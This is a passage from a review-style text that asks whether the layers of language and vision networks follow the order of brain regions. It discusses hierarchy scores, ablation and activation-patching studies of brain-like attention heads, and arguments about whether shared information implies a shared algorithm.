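$f_i$ is the rank of unit $i$'s layer and $g_i$ is the rank of its best region, with tied units given their average rank. Suppose a network has three layers with two units each. If the best regions are V1 and V1 in the first layer, V2 and V4 in the second, and V4 and the higher visual cortex in the third, the score is 0.92. If every layer has one unit that matches V1 and one that matches the higher visual cortex, the score is 0. Differences between units in the same layer therefore lower the score, but averaging over each layer could hide these differences.

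The researchers also calculated the score in the other direction by finding the best layer for each voxel, and averaged the two scores. Their data came from three people who viewed 1,250 photographs. Predicting one person's brain activity from another's gave a score of 0.59, which they treat as an upper bound.

More accurate networks had lower scores (r = −0.73), although they predicted activity in V4 and the higher visual cortex better (r = 0.76 and 0.68). A network can therefore predict individual regions well even if its layers don't follow the order of those regions. The review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* makes a similar point about Brain-Score, an older measure that averages a network's fit to two visual areas and to behaviour. Most of the networks scored lower with random weights, so their architecture alone does not explain the match in order.

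None of the 29 networks was a transformer, but some had skip connections, which carry information past a layer much as residual connections do in transformers. In these networks, the best-matching region tended to move back and forth between V1 and V3 as depth increased. Adding skip connections to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, lowered its score only slightly, so skip connections are probably not the main reason for the low scores.

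The score does not correct for smoothness or for differences in signal quality between regions, although the researchers excluded units that no region could predict. Scores from the two directions correlated at only 0.54 across networks, so a ranking of networks depends partly on which direction a study uses.

### Controls in the main studies

| Study | Order tested | Controls on the data | Controls on the model | Replication |
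|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Seven networks, interpreted with the principal gradient | Random brain graphs | Graph size and density, other position vectors | Four vision transformers for the layer trend |
| Kumar and colleagues | Ten regions from auditory to medial cortex | Continuous test segments, word and phoneme rates | Shuffled heads, untrained BERT for the analysis of grammar | BERT and GPT-2 |
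| *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* | 416 parcels and seven networks | Whole runs held out, static word vectors | Swapped layer labels, variance divided between first and last embeddings | Three languages, several models |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Time after word onset | Predicted and unpredicted words | Blends of the first and last layers | GPT2-XL and Llama 2 |
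| Mischler and colleagues | Distance from auditory cortex, response time | Shuffled test data | Limited context | 12 models, two halves of the patients |
| Raugel and colleagues (audiobooks) | Time after word onset | Predictable and unpredictable words | Untrained models, limited context | 22 models, three people |
| Raugel and colleagues (photographs) | Distance from V1, time after image onset | Separate fMRI and MEG recordings | Untrained model, different training images | Eight versions of DINOv3 |
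| Nonaka and colleagues | V1 to higher visual cortex | Separate test images | Untrained networks, altered architectures | 29 networks, three people |

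## Removing or changing the brain-like parts of a model

The model might not use the parts that resemble the brain, even if the match between layers and brain regions passed every statistical control. Suppose an attention head's output reflects whether each word is concrete or abstract, and activity in some brain region does too. The head will predict that activity even if no later layer uses its output. Such heads are quite possible, because the softmax makes every head spread its attention over the available tokens whether or not the result affects the model's answer.

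Researchers can test whether a model relies on its brain-like parts by changing those parts and measuring whether the model performs worse. The results so far are mixed. The attention heads that best match one EEG signal are mostly not the ones a model depends on most, but training a language model to no longer match fMRI data makes it worse at language tasks. Only one of these studies tests the order of layers. It used a convolutional image network, and the usual order disappeared.

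### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes part of a model, typically by setting an attention head's output to zero, and the drop in performance indicates how much the model relied on that part. Activation patching instead overwrites some of the model's internal activations with ones saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

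*PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts: "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Researchers run the model on both, then run the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation carries information that can change the answer. If $p$ is the probability of "Paris", the size of the effect is

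$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{Colosseum}}}{p_{\text{Eiffel}}-p_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

If the probability is 0.90 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, 0.02 for the Colosseum prompt and 0.46 after patching, the effect is (0.46 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.5.

Results from both methods are easy to misread. A small effect may mean only that several circuits do the same job, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. A large effect may come partly from the intervention putting the model in a state that never occurred in training, a risk that *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) raises about setting heads to zero. Patching results also depend on the metric and on how researchers corrupt the prompt, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023).

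Huang found that one natural way to code the ablation of a single head in GPT-2 instead zeroes a mixture of all the heads in the layer. The five heads that seemed most important under this method were all different from the five found with the correct method.

### Brain-like heads in a pattern-completion task

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, by Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, reports the most direct test. The researchers ranked attention heads by their similarity to brain activity recorded during a task, removed them, and tested the models on a text version of the same task.

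The task used eight patterns of icons. Each person saw seven icons in a pattern, such as AAABAAA, and chose the missing eighth, in this case B. Each time a person's eyes settled on an icon, the researchers took the next 600 milliseconds of EEG and averaged the signal across 17 electrodes at the front of the head. This gave one waveform per pattern for the whole group, and comparing every pair of waveforms gave 28 dissimilarities.

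Seventeen language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters received words or symbols in place of icons, after three solved examples. For instance, "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" should continue with "risk". Every head received three scores:

- The brain score is the rank correlation between the 28 dissimilarities in the head's output and those in the EEG.
- The patching score estimates how much the correct answer gains in probability when the head's average output from intact prompts replaces its output in prompts with scrambled patterns.
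- The concept score measures how consistently the head's output groups items by pattern, whether they use English words, German words or symbols.

Brain scores and patching scores were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation averaged 0.017 over the 17 models and never exceeded 0.077. Brain scores correlated slightly more with concept scores, averaging 0.10, but the correlation was positive in the Llama models and negative in the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

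Pinier and colleagues then ranked the heads by each score, set them to zero from the highest-ranked down, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. For the patching score, the extra drop peaked at 42.6 percentage points, with 12.5% of heads removed. For the concept score, the peak was 20.7 points. For the brain score, it was 12.8 points, with 24.5% of heads removed.

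The gap between 42.6 and 12.8 is partly due to how the heads were chosen, because the patching score selects heads for their effect on the correct answer. Random removal is a fairer baseline for testing whether a model uses its brain-like heads at all. By that standard, the models do use them to some extent, since removing brain-ranked heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models.

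A noisy brain score could also hide a real relation. If the 28 dissimilarities were independent, and the heads were too, the highest of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B would score about 0.6 by chance. Testing 17 models does not reduce this problem, because all are compared with the same EEG data. The EEG signal may also reflect looking and attention as much as reasoning, and different heads could score highest with another brain area or recording method.

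### Novelty and repetition heads

To find out what the brain-like heads do, Pinier and colleagues grouped the 20 highest-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-70B by where they attend. Nine "novelty" heads attended more to a symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Seven "repetition" heads attended more to repeated symbols, and the other four formed a third group. Similar profiles appeared in the other models.

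Repetition heads seemed to contribute somewhat to accuracy, since removing them lowered it by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads did. Removing novelty heads was usually less harmful than removing random ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 most novelty-like heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%.

Yet the attention of novelty heads correlated with human gaze in every model, at 0.37 on average, after the researchers removed general preferences for certain positions. Repetition heads had a negative correlation. It is unclear why novelty heads match human gaze. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs once is also the answer, and the correlation for novelty heads was 0.47 in those patterns but only 0.12 in the other three. People may look at that symbol because it is unusual or because they have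 worked out that it comes next.

Novelty heads made up 44% of the 20 most brain-like heads and 47% of all heads, so a novelty profile does not make a head brain-like.

### Why a removed head's layer matters

The main comparison removed an equal number of random heads but did not take them from the same layers, which matters because some layers are much more critical than others. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing six chosen attention layers from a small Qwen model raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average. The results varied widely because some random sets included critical early layers.

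Novelty heads could therefore look harmless because of which layers they are in. A smaller test by Pinier and colleagues suggests that this is a real problem. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 130 repetition heads from layers 16 to 35 lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing 130 novelty heads from the same or nearby layers lowered it by 15 points, which reverses the main result. Removing just 25 random heads with neither profile, spread across layers in the same proportions as the repetition heads, lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average. Per head, the repetition heads were therefore less important than their neighbours. The test covers one model and 200 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it shows that accounting for location can reverse the comparison.

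Removing heads is even harder to interpret when the claim is about depth, because if taking brain-like heads out of deep layers did little damage, the cause could be the heads themselves or their depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports an apparent finding that depth explained. Layers just after a concept's representation had settled seemed to be the best place to look for the concept, and they outperformed the usual choice of layer in 69% of 493 comparisons. But they outperformed control layers at a similar depth in only 53%, no better than chance.

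For each layer where *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed selected heads, its control removed the same number of other heads from that layer.

Even with such controls, the pattern-completion study would not test whether the order of layers matches the order of brain regions, because it compares every attention head with a single frontal signal.

### Units that respond to language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, found parts of language models that are both important and brain-like. They used the test that neuroscientists use to locate the language network in a person's brain, which compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. They treated each number in each layer's output embedding as a unit and, without using brain data, selected the units that responded most strongly to sentences over made-up words.

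They then set these units to zero in ten models and tested them on three sets of language tasks. These are the average scores over the ten models:

| Units removed | Language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 73 |
| 0.125% | 61 | 73 |
| 1% | 45 | 71 |

Removing the language units also made the models' text incoherent. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" without its top 1% of language units, but it still completed the familiar sentence when random units were removed instead. The damage is so general that it is hard to tell which computation the language units contribute to. The random units came from anywhere in the model, so the layers the units came from could again explain part of the difference.

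The language units also predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did, but only in small sets. The advantage was significant for the top 0.03% and 0.06% of units in one fMRI data set, and up to the top 0.25% in the other. Neither data set showed a significant advantage at 1%, the level at which removing units did the most damage. The units whose removal harms the model therefore overlap with the units that match the brain, but the study does not show that they are the same.

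AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the approach with tests for two higher-order systems: the multiple-demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult tasks, and the theory-of-mind network, which is active when people think about other minds. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for the multiple-demand network and four of ten for the theory-of-mind network.

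Theory-of-mind units were spread more widely across the layers than language units were. If deeper layers matched higher-order brain networks, theory-of-mind units should be concentrated in the deep layers. This evidence against such a match is weak because the test used only ten stories of each kind, and noise alone would scatter the selected units.

### Training a model away from the brain

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) changed whole models instead of removing parts. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to become worse at predicting the fMRI activity of people reading *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme, while still predicting the words of the text.

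Their method adds a second output to the model, which learns to predict brain activity from its embeddings. Training then reverses the usual correction for the rest of the model. In simplified form, each step changes the shared weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\left(\omega_{\text{text}}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{text}}-\omega_{\text{brain}}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{brain}}\right)$$

where the two $L$ terms are the errors in predicting text and brain activity, the $\omega$ terms set their importance, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The second minus sign pushes the model towards embeddings from which the added output cannot recover brain activity. A control model went through the same training with the fMRI scans in shuffled order, so it faced the same disruption without losing any particular information about the brain.

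Merlin and Toneva compared the control model with the model trained to match the brain less, using more than 200 data sets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Overall, the control model performed better significantly more often. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama but fell just short of significance for GPT-2 trained on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055). For GPT-2 trained on the radio stories, the results were inconsistent, and the training had removed less of the match with the brain. A third version, trained to predict brain activity better, outperformed the control in every setting but did not always outperform the original model.

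These results show that information useful for predicting fMRI is also useful for language tasks, but not that resemblance to the brain is itself necessary. If brain activity varies with word meaning, removing the information that predicts it will also remove information about meaning, and performance will drop on any task that depends on meaning. The tasks also rely on probes, so they do not show whether the model can still use the information. Merlin and Toneva measured the model's match with the brain only at the last layer, so their study cannot separate the roles of shallow and deep layers.

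### How the results can all hold

The three studies chose which parts of a model to examine in different ways, which may explain why they seem to disagree. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units that respond to language and then found that these resembled the brain, whereas Pinier and colleagues selected heads that resemble the brain and then found that many of them mattered little. Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 heads are brain-like, and these include all 10 of its critical heads. Only 5% of the brain-like heads are then critical, even though every critical head is brain-like.

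Redundancy can explain why the head removals and the training study seem to conflict. If 50 heads carry the same information about word meaning, the model still has that information after a few are removed. Training against brain prediction penalises the information wherever it reaches the embedding, so no copies remain. The studies also used different brain data and tasks, with EEG from a visual puzzle in Pinier and colleagues' study and fMRI from reading in the other two. Pinier and colleagues note that their findings need not conflict with those of the other studies.

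A fourth study changed how well models match the brain without removing any of their parts. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used either an instruction in the prompt or further training to turn three language models into "experts" in six domains, including sensory, social and abstract content. In all 18 combinations of model, method and fMRI data set, the experts tended to predict the brain regions for their own domain better than the other experts did, and the difference was significant in 12. Irrelevant instructions, such as one to be an expert in restoring typewriters, did not have a comparable effect.

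The overall brain scores barely changed, so an average over the whole brain would have missed the shift. The study did not compare layers, but if an instruction can move a model's match towards sensory or abstract regions without changing its weights or number of layers, depth cannot be the only thing that determines which regions a model matches best.

### Brain activity inside an image network

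*Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, by Sexton and Love, comes closest to testing by intervention whether layers and brain regions follow the same order. It uses a form of activation patching that replaces a layer's activity with activity from a brain. If V1 corresponds to an early layer, then V1 activity, translated into that layer's activations, should let the rest of the network recognise the picture being viewed.

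The researchers used VGG-16, a convolutional network that names the object in a photograph. They split it at layer $q$ into a first part $g_q$ and a second part $g'_q$, and fitted a linear translation $W$ from brain activity $b$ to the layer's normal activity. For new photographs, they compared

$$g'_q\left(g_q(\text{image})\right)\quad\text{with}\quad g'_q(Wb)$$

so the network received only brain activity in the second case. They did this for several layers and visual regions, with two sets of human fMRI data and one set of recordings from neurons in macaques.

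Every region, including V1, worked best when its activity entered a late layer. When Sexton and Love analysed the macaque data in the ordinary way, by predicting neurons' activity from the layers, they found the usual pattern, with early regions matching early layers and late regions matching late ones. The same recordings can therefore support or contradict a match in order, depending on whether the test measures what a region's activity mostly varies with or what a network can use that activity for.

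They explain this by feedback. Most activity in an early visual area may follow edges and contrast, while a smaller part carries information about the object fed back from higher areas. The timing in the macaques fits this account. Overall firing in V4 helped predict later firing in the higher-level inferior temporal cortex. But for the information the network could use to recognise objects, the influence ran first from the inferior temporal cortex to V4.

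A more ordinary explanation is that late layers are easier to predict from brain activity. Predicting an early layer requires details of the picture that fMRI may be too coarse to supply, while predicting a late layer requires little more than the kind of object. When Sexton and Love used the pictures' own pixels in place of brain activity, the earliest layers worked best, so the method does not always favour late ones. They also added random noise to a layer and found that later layers reduced it instead of amplifying it. But pixels are far cleaner than fMRI, and errors in translating brain activity into layer activity are unlikely to be random in the same way. The result is strong evidence that early visual areas contain some information about objects, but weaker evidence that they correspond to late layers.

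### A test of shallow and deep heads

None of these studies removes shallow and deep brain-matched heads separately to see whether doing so impairs different abilities. An image transformer would be a good model to test, because its input resembles that of the visual system. Researchers would use half of the brain data to choose the shallow heads that best match early visual cortex and the deep heads that best match a higher-order region, then confirm the matches in the other half. They would remove each set in turn and test the model on a sensory-like task, such as judging the angle of a line, and an integrative one, such as deciding whether two people in a scene are working together.

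For each set and task, the useful measure is the excess loss: the damage from removing the brain-matched heads minus the average damage from removing the same number of other heads in the same layers. Invented numbers show the pattern that an order match predicts:

| Heads removed | Excess loss, sensory-like task | Excess loss, integrative task |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, matched to early visual cortex | 8 | 3 |
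| Deep, matched to a higher-order region | 2 | 9 |

The interaction is (9 − 2) − (3 − 8) = 12 points. Subtracting the loss caused by damaging layer-matched heads is essential because deep layers build on shallow ones, so damage near the input tends to harm every task.

To separate the effect of depth from the effect of matching the brain, an experiment could also test deep heads that match early visual cortex and shallow heads that match the higher-order region. If the match itself is informative, the deep heads that match early visual cortex should matter more for judging angles than other deep heads.

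The tasks need to be of intermediate difficulty so that accuracy can rise or fall. Huang found that GPT-2 scored 0% on simple additions, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, although the probability of the right answer could still change. Researchers should also repeat the removals, replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two methods gave similar results. Removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut its score on a set of mathematics problems by about 40% and its general performance by 1%, so losses can be specific enough for this design to detect.

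The effects of removing heads from a language model would be harder to interpret, partly because its input is text. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the prediction for the current token but had little effect on later ones. Removing deep heads might therefore harm any task that requires an immediate answer, whether or not it involves integrating a long context.

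If removing the brain-matched heads from the image transformer did no more damage than removing their neighbours, the order of layers could still describe where brain-like information appears. It would not identify the parts the model relies on for sensory or integrative tasks.

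## What a matching order implies about shared computation

Suppose every control succeeded, and the shallow layers of a transformer really did match sensory cortex best while its deeper layers matched higher-order networks. The two systems might then process a sentence in the same steps. They might also take quite different steps and just hold similar information at similar stages. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* makes this distinction between predicting the brain's activity and computing as the brain does. The possible conclusions, from weakest to strongest, are:

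| Conclusion | Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | A layer and a brain region both vary with some property of the stimulus | An encoding model predicts the region's responses to new stimuli better than simple features do |
| Shared geometry | Both treat the same stimuli as alike | Representational similarity analysis gives a score near the noise ceiling for varied stimuli |
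| Shared order of stages | Layers and regions line up from first to last | Early layers do best in sensory regions and late layers in higher-order ones, across people, stimuli and models |
| Shared algorithm | Both transform the input through the same steps | Both respond alike to inputs chosen to separate rival procedures, and to interventions at corresponding steps |
| Shared mechanism | Corresponding parts, connected in corresponding ways, carry out those steps | Recordings and interventions show neural circuits doing what heads and feed-forward networks do |

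Chen and colleagues' graph comparison does not even show that the model and the brain have information in common, because its graphs contain no stimulus. In the first version of their paper, they warn that scores from such comparisons can mislead without rigorous controls.

A layer and a brain region can carry the same information but have different geometry. Suppose both record whether a picture shows an animal and whether it is bright. If the layer gives the animal ten times as much weight as brightness, a dark dog is closer to a bright dog than to a dark teapot. If the region gives brightness ten times as much weight as the animal, the dark dog is closer to the dark teapot. An encoding model would still predict the region from the layer perfectly, because its regression can rescale the layer's numbers.

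Shared geometry doesn't guarantee a shared order. An image classifier goes from pixels to a category, while an image generator can go from a category to pixels. The two could arrange the same pictures in similar ways at several stages but pass through those stages in opposite directions.

### Two ways to sort a list

Two systems can also share an order of stages but use different algorithms, as two standard methods for sorting numbers show. Bubble sort goes through the list from left to right, swaps any neighbours in the wrong order, then starts again. Merge sort first sorts the numbers in pairs, then merges the sorted pairs by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. We can measure the disorder at each stage by counting the pairs of numbers in the wrong order.

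| | Start | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort: list | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bubble sort: pairs out of order | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Merge sort: list | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Finished |
| Merge sort: pairs out of order | 6 | 4 | 0 | Finished |

If we match each stage of bubble sort to the merge sort stage with the most similar disorder, 6 goes with 6, 3 with 4, and both 1 and 0 with 0. The stages match in order even though the procedures are different. Any method that sorts a list gradually has to reduce its disorder, so we can learn little about the method from a steady fall in disorder. Abstraction may be similar, because a system that gets from sounds or pixels to meaning will probably represent simple properties before complex ones, whatever method it uses.

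A well-chosen input can reveal the difference between the two methods. Starting from 3, 4, 1, 2, which has 4 pairs out of order, bubble sort has 2 after its first pass and 0 after its second. Merge sort still has 4 after its first stage, because each half of the list is already sorted, and 0 after its second.

An intervention can also distinguish the two algorithms. If we start from 4, 3, 2, 1 again and swap the first and last numbers after stage 1, merge sort still sorts the list correctly. The usual version of bubble sort finishes with 1, 2, 4, 3, because it doesn't check the last place again after the first pass.

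### From algorithm to mechanism

Even the same algorithm can run on different mechanisms, as when a person sorts cards by hand and a computer sorts numbers by the same rule. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a less obvious example. Modern processors predict which instructions a program will need next and execute them early, so the steps the hardware performs can differ from those the programmer wrote.

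Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe similar gaps in research on brains and artificial networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Information about an object's category is present across much of the human visual system, but only some of it predicts how people categorise the object. Shared information may therefore play no part in the computation. This fits the finding that removing brain-like heads does less damage than removing heads chosen for their causal effect.

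Interventions can also mislead. In zebra finches, silencing one song area disrupts singing immediately, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. The immediate effect seems to come partly from disturbing other circuits. A similar loss of performance in a brain and a model would therefore be weak evidence that the damaged parts do the same job.

Researchers can show how parts work together by comparing several interventions. Hu and colleagues cite a study of mice preparing to move. When the researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its preparatory activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side can evidently restore the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone. Claims of a shared mechanism need such evidence from both the brain and the transformer.

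### Guest and Martin's objection

Guest and Martin argue that the literature often relies, at least implicitly, on the following argument. If a model correlates with brain data, it does what people do. The model correlates with brain data. Therefore, it does what people do. The conclusion follows from the premises, but few scientists would accept the first premise if they saw it written down. The reverse is more plausible: if a model does what people do, it will correlate with brain data. But then a correlation doesn't prove that the model does what people do, and inferring that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

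Their main example is two clocks that look the same and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. You can predict the time on either clock perfectly from the other, but you can't learn how one works inside by opening the other.

They also point out that researchers treat successes and failures differently. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image network label a panda as a gibbon. Such networks correlate with brain data but make errors that people do not, so they are a counterexample to the idea that this correlation is enough to show that a network does what people do. Researchers usually conclude that the networks need adjusting, and keep interpreting good correlations as before.

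An obvious reply is that science rarely offers proof, and that a successful prediction can still make a hypothesis more likely. Guest and Martin accept that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy, but argue that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from. Bayes' rule shows what this means for an order match. If $A$ is the hypothesis that the brain and the model share an algorithm, $B$ the hypothesis that they do not, and $M$ an order match, then

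$$\frac{P(A\mid M)}{P(B\mid M)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(M\mid A)}{P(M\mid B)}$$

Suppose there is a 20% probability that the transformer and the cortex share an algorithm, and a 90% chance that their orders match if they do. If the orders also have a 60% chance of matching when the algorithms differ, finding a match raises the probability of a shared algorithm only to 27%. If that chance were 9%, the probability would rise to 71%. These numbers are invented, but the higher chance is probably more realistic because many procedures produce the same broad order, as in the sorting example.

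With the 60% figure, failing to find an order match would lower the probability from 20% to 6%, so not finding a match could be more informative than finding one. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* goes further, calling a lack of predictive ability a clear sign that a model is not equivalent to the brain. That is too strong for most of the studies here, since noisy recordings or a short context can also make a prediction fail.

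### Generally useful features

Language models that predict the next word better also tend to predict brain activity better, which some researchers take as evidence for predictive coding in the brain. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, suggest instead that predicting words is just one of many ways to discover features of language that are useful for almost any task, so models and brains could match without sharing an algorithm.

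One study compared 97 sets of vectors from language models, translation models and simpler language tools. It measured how well each set predicted the next word and the fMRI responses of five people who had each listened to about five hours of stories. It also measured how well each set could reproduce the others (its "general transfer performance"). To keep large vectors from having an advantage, the researchers first compressed the relevant information to 20 numbers.

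| Property of the vectors | Correlation with brain score |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Reproducing the other vectors in general | 0.864 |
| Reproducing vectors from an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

Vectors that contain many kinds of information about language score well on all three measures, and this is a much more likely explanation for the correlations than a shared objective. If the first correlation showed that the brain's objective is to predict words, the third would suggest that its objective is to translate English into German, but none of the listeners spoke fluent German.

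The first two correlations do not differ significantly, so they cannot show that general usefulness is the right explanation. Antonello and Huth acknowledge this and do not present their results as evidence against predictive coding. But they also found that the twelfth layer of GPT-2 Small, which is best at predicting the next word, explained no significant variance in brain activity beyond what the ninth explained. This supports their account, as does the fact that brain scores in some models tend to peak where intrinsic dimension peaks.

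Their argument concerns how well vectors predict the brain, but it extends naturally to the order of layers. If some generally useful features depend on others, as the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words, many systems will develop the simpler ones first. The order would then be partly a property of language.

### The case for controlled experiments

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object to the experiments used in most comparisons. Researchers typically show people and models many pictures that differ in shape, colour, texture and size at once, then calculate one overall score. The score does not show which of these properties produced a good prediction. If a person recognises a car by its shape and a network recognises it by its texture, the network may still predict the person's brain activity, because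 car shapes and car textures usually appear together.

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property and keep the others the same, for example by showing the same objects as photographs and as line drawings. Bowers and colleagues note that Brain-Score includes data from such an experiment but averages over its conditions, which discards the differences between them. They conclude that image networks account for almost no findings from psychology.

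*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) reports an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao that illustrates the problem. Two students pass an exam with the same mark, but one of them cheated. Another exam with the same questions will not distinguish them. New questions that require understanding probably will, just as the list 3, 4, 1, 2 distinguishes the two ways of sorting.

A defender of prediction can reply that predicting responses to thousands of new photographs is a demanding test. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that most models from psychology cannot identify objects in natural images at all. A theory that explains ten experiments but cannot process a photograph is also incomplete. On this view, good prediction is legitimate evidence for a model because it rules out the many theories that cannot make such predictions. But it becomes a weak guide once many different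 networks predict well. Anderson, Storrs and Fleming (2023), in *Where do the hypotheses come from?*, a commentary on Bowers and colleagues, agree that many models score about equally well.

Anderson and colleagues defend networks as a source of hypotheses about how vision develops. People misjudge how glossy a surface is when its shape or lighting changes. A network trained to give the correct gloss did not predict these judgements, but networks trained to summarise and predict images without gloss labels made the same pattern of errors as people. Shared errors are better evidence of similar processing than shared successes, because any good method will get the right answers, but only some will also make the same mistakes. Even so, the result supports a similar way of learning from images more than it supports any particular sequence of processing steps.

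In another commentary, Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) cite an experiment in which people learned both rules from a real language and invented rules that no human language uses, such as ones based only on a word's position in the sentence. Only the real rules engaged Broca's area. If a transformer's layers match the brain's stages because the two share an algorithm, real and invented rules should also engage different parts of the transformer.

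### The case for convergence

The best argument for inferring more from a match comes from convergent evolution. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes independently because both had to form images from light. Shen and colleagues argue that brains and artificial networks converge in the same way when they face the same tasks. In their study, similarity to the brain had a correlation of 0.89 with language models' performance on a set of standard tests and 0.53 with vision models' accuracy on ImageNet.

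Shen and colleagues also followed models during training. In the Pythia language models, similarity to the brain levelled off after about 10% of training, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half their maximum. The researchers suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards good performance. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't show that the step is necessary. A model could learn early to distinguish captions about people and animals from other captions, and learn the skills that the tests require later. Making that distinction may be enough to match much of the brain's response to photographs.

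Better performance also does not seem to make a network's order of stages more like the brain's, since the more accurate networks in Nonaka and colleagues' comparison had lower brain hierarchy scores.

Huh and colleagues proposed a broader version of the convergence argument in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, they increasingly represent the same things as alike, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. The proposed reason is that pictures and text both reflect the same world. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find them, and training favours simple solutions. If brains also learn from that world under similar pressures, they should arrive at much the same representation.

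The hypothesis gives a good reason to expect shared information and shared geometry, but much less reason to expect a shared algorithm, because it predicts agreement even between systems with very different architectures. This makes a match more likely when the algorithms differ, and therefore weaker evidence that they are the same. Similarly, octopus and human eyes both focus light with a lens, but the light-sensitive cells in an octopus's eye face the incoming light, while ours face away from it.

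### Could the cortex compute attention?

Another argument that transformers and the brain share a mechanism is based on anatomy. In *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, Granier and Senn (2025) propose a circuit through which real neurons could perform the computations of several attention heads. The circuit connects the cortex with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with every cortical area.

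In one proposal, signals from the thalamus supply the queries, keys and values. Cells near the surface of the cortex compare a query with a key, and the result controls how strongly deeper cells pass on the value. Cells in the thalamus then add up the outputs of several cortical areas, much as a transformer adds up the outputs of its heads. Experiments have found that the surface cells do adjust the strength of the deeper cells' responses.

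The softmax seemed difficult to build from neurons, so Granier and Senn replaced it with a simpler weighting called linear attention:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_i)}{\sum_{m}\phi(k_m)\cdot\phi(q_i)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $\phi$ is a function that maps every number to a positive one. Each pair of tokens needs its own small column of cells, so $n$ tokens need $n^2$ columns. In rodents, the area of cortex that processes whisker touch has 33 large columns, each with room for about 33 small ones. This area, with roughly 100,000 neurons, could therefore act as a head that handles 33 tokens. By the same estimate, a whole mouse cortex would have room for about 100 heads.

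Granier and Senn's proposal shows that this kind of attention is compatible with much of the known anatomy, which weakens the objection that neurons could not compute it. It does not show that neurons actually compute it, and Granier and Senn say they are not claiming that the brain implements transformers. They also leave the feed-forward networks, normalisation and residual stream for future work.

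Even if Granier and Senn are right, their circuit would not support a match between the order of layers and the order of cortical areas. It pairs a cortical area with a head rather than a layer, and its areas work in parallel before the thalamus combines their results, which Granier and Senn describe as a shallow hierarchy. Two cortical areas would then be more like two heads in the same layer than an early and a late layer. A chain of such circuits could add depth, but the proposal does not show that the cortical hierarchy is such a chain.

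### Differences that a shared mechanism must explain

According to *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*, researchers who use a network to explain brain mechanisms must at least relate the network's operations and parameters to those of the brain. At least four differences between transformers and the brain make this difficult.

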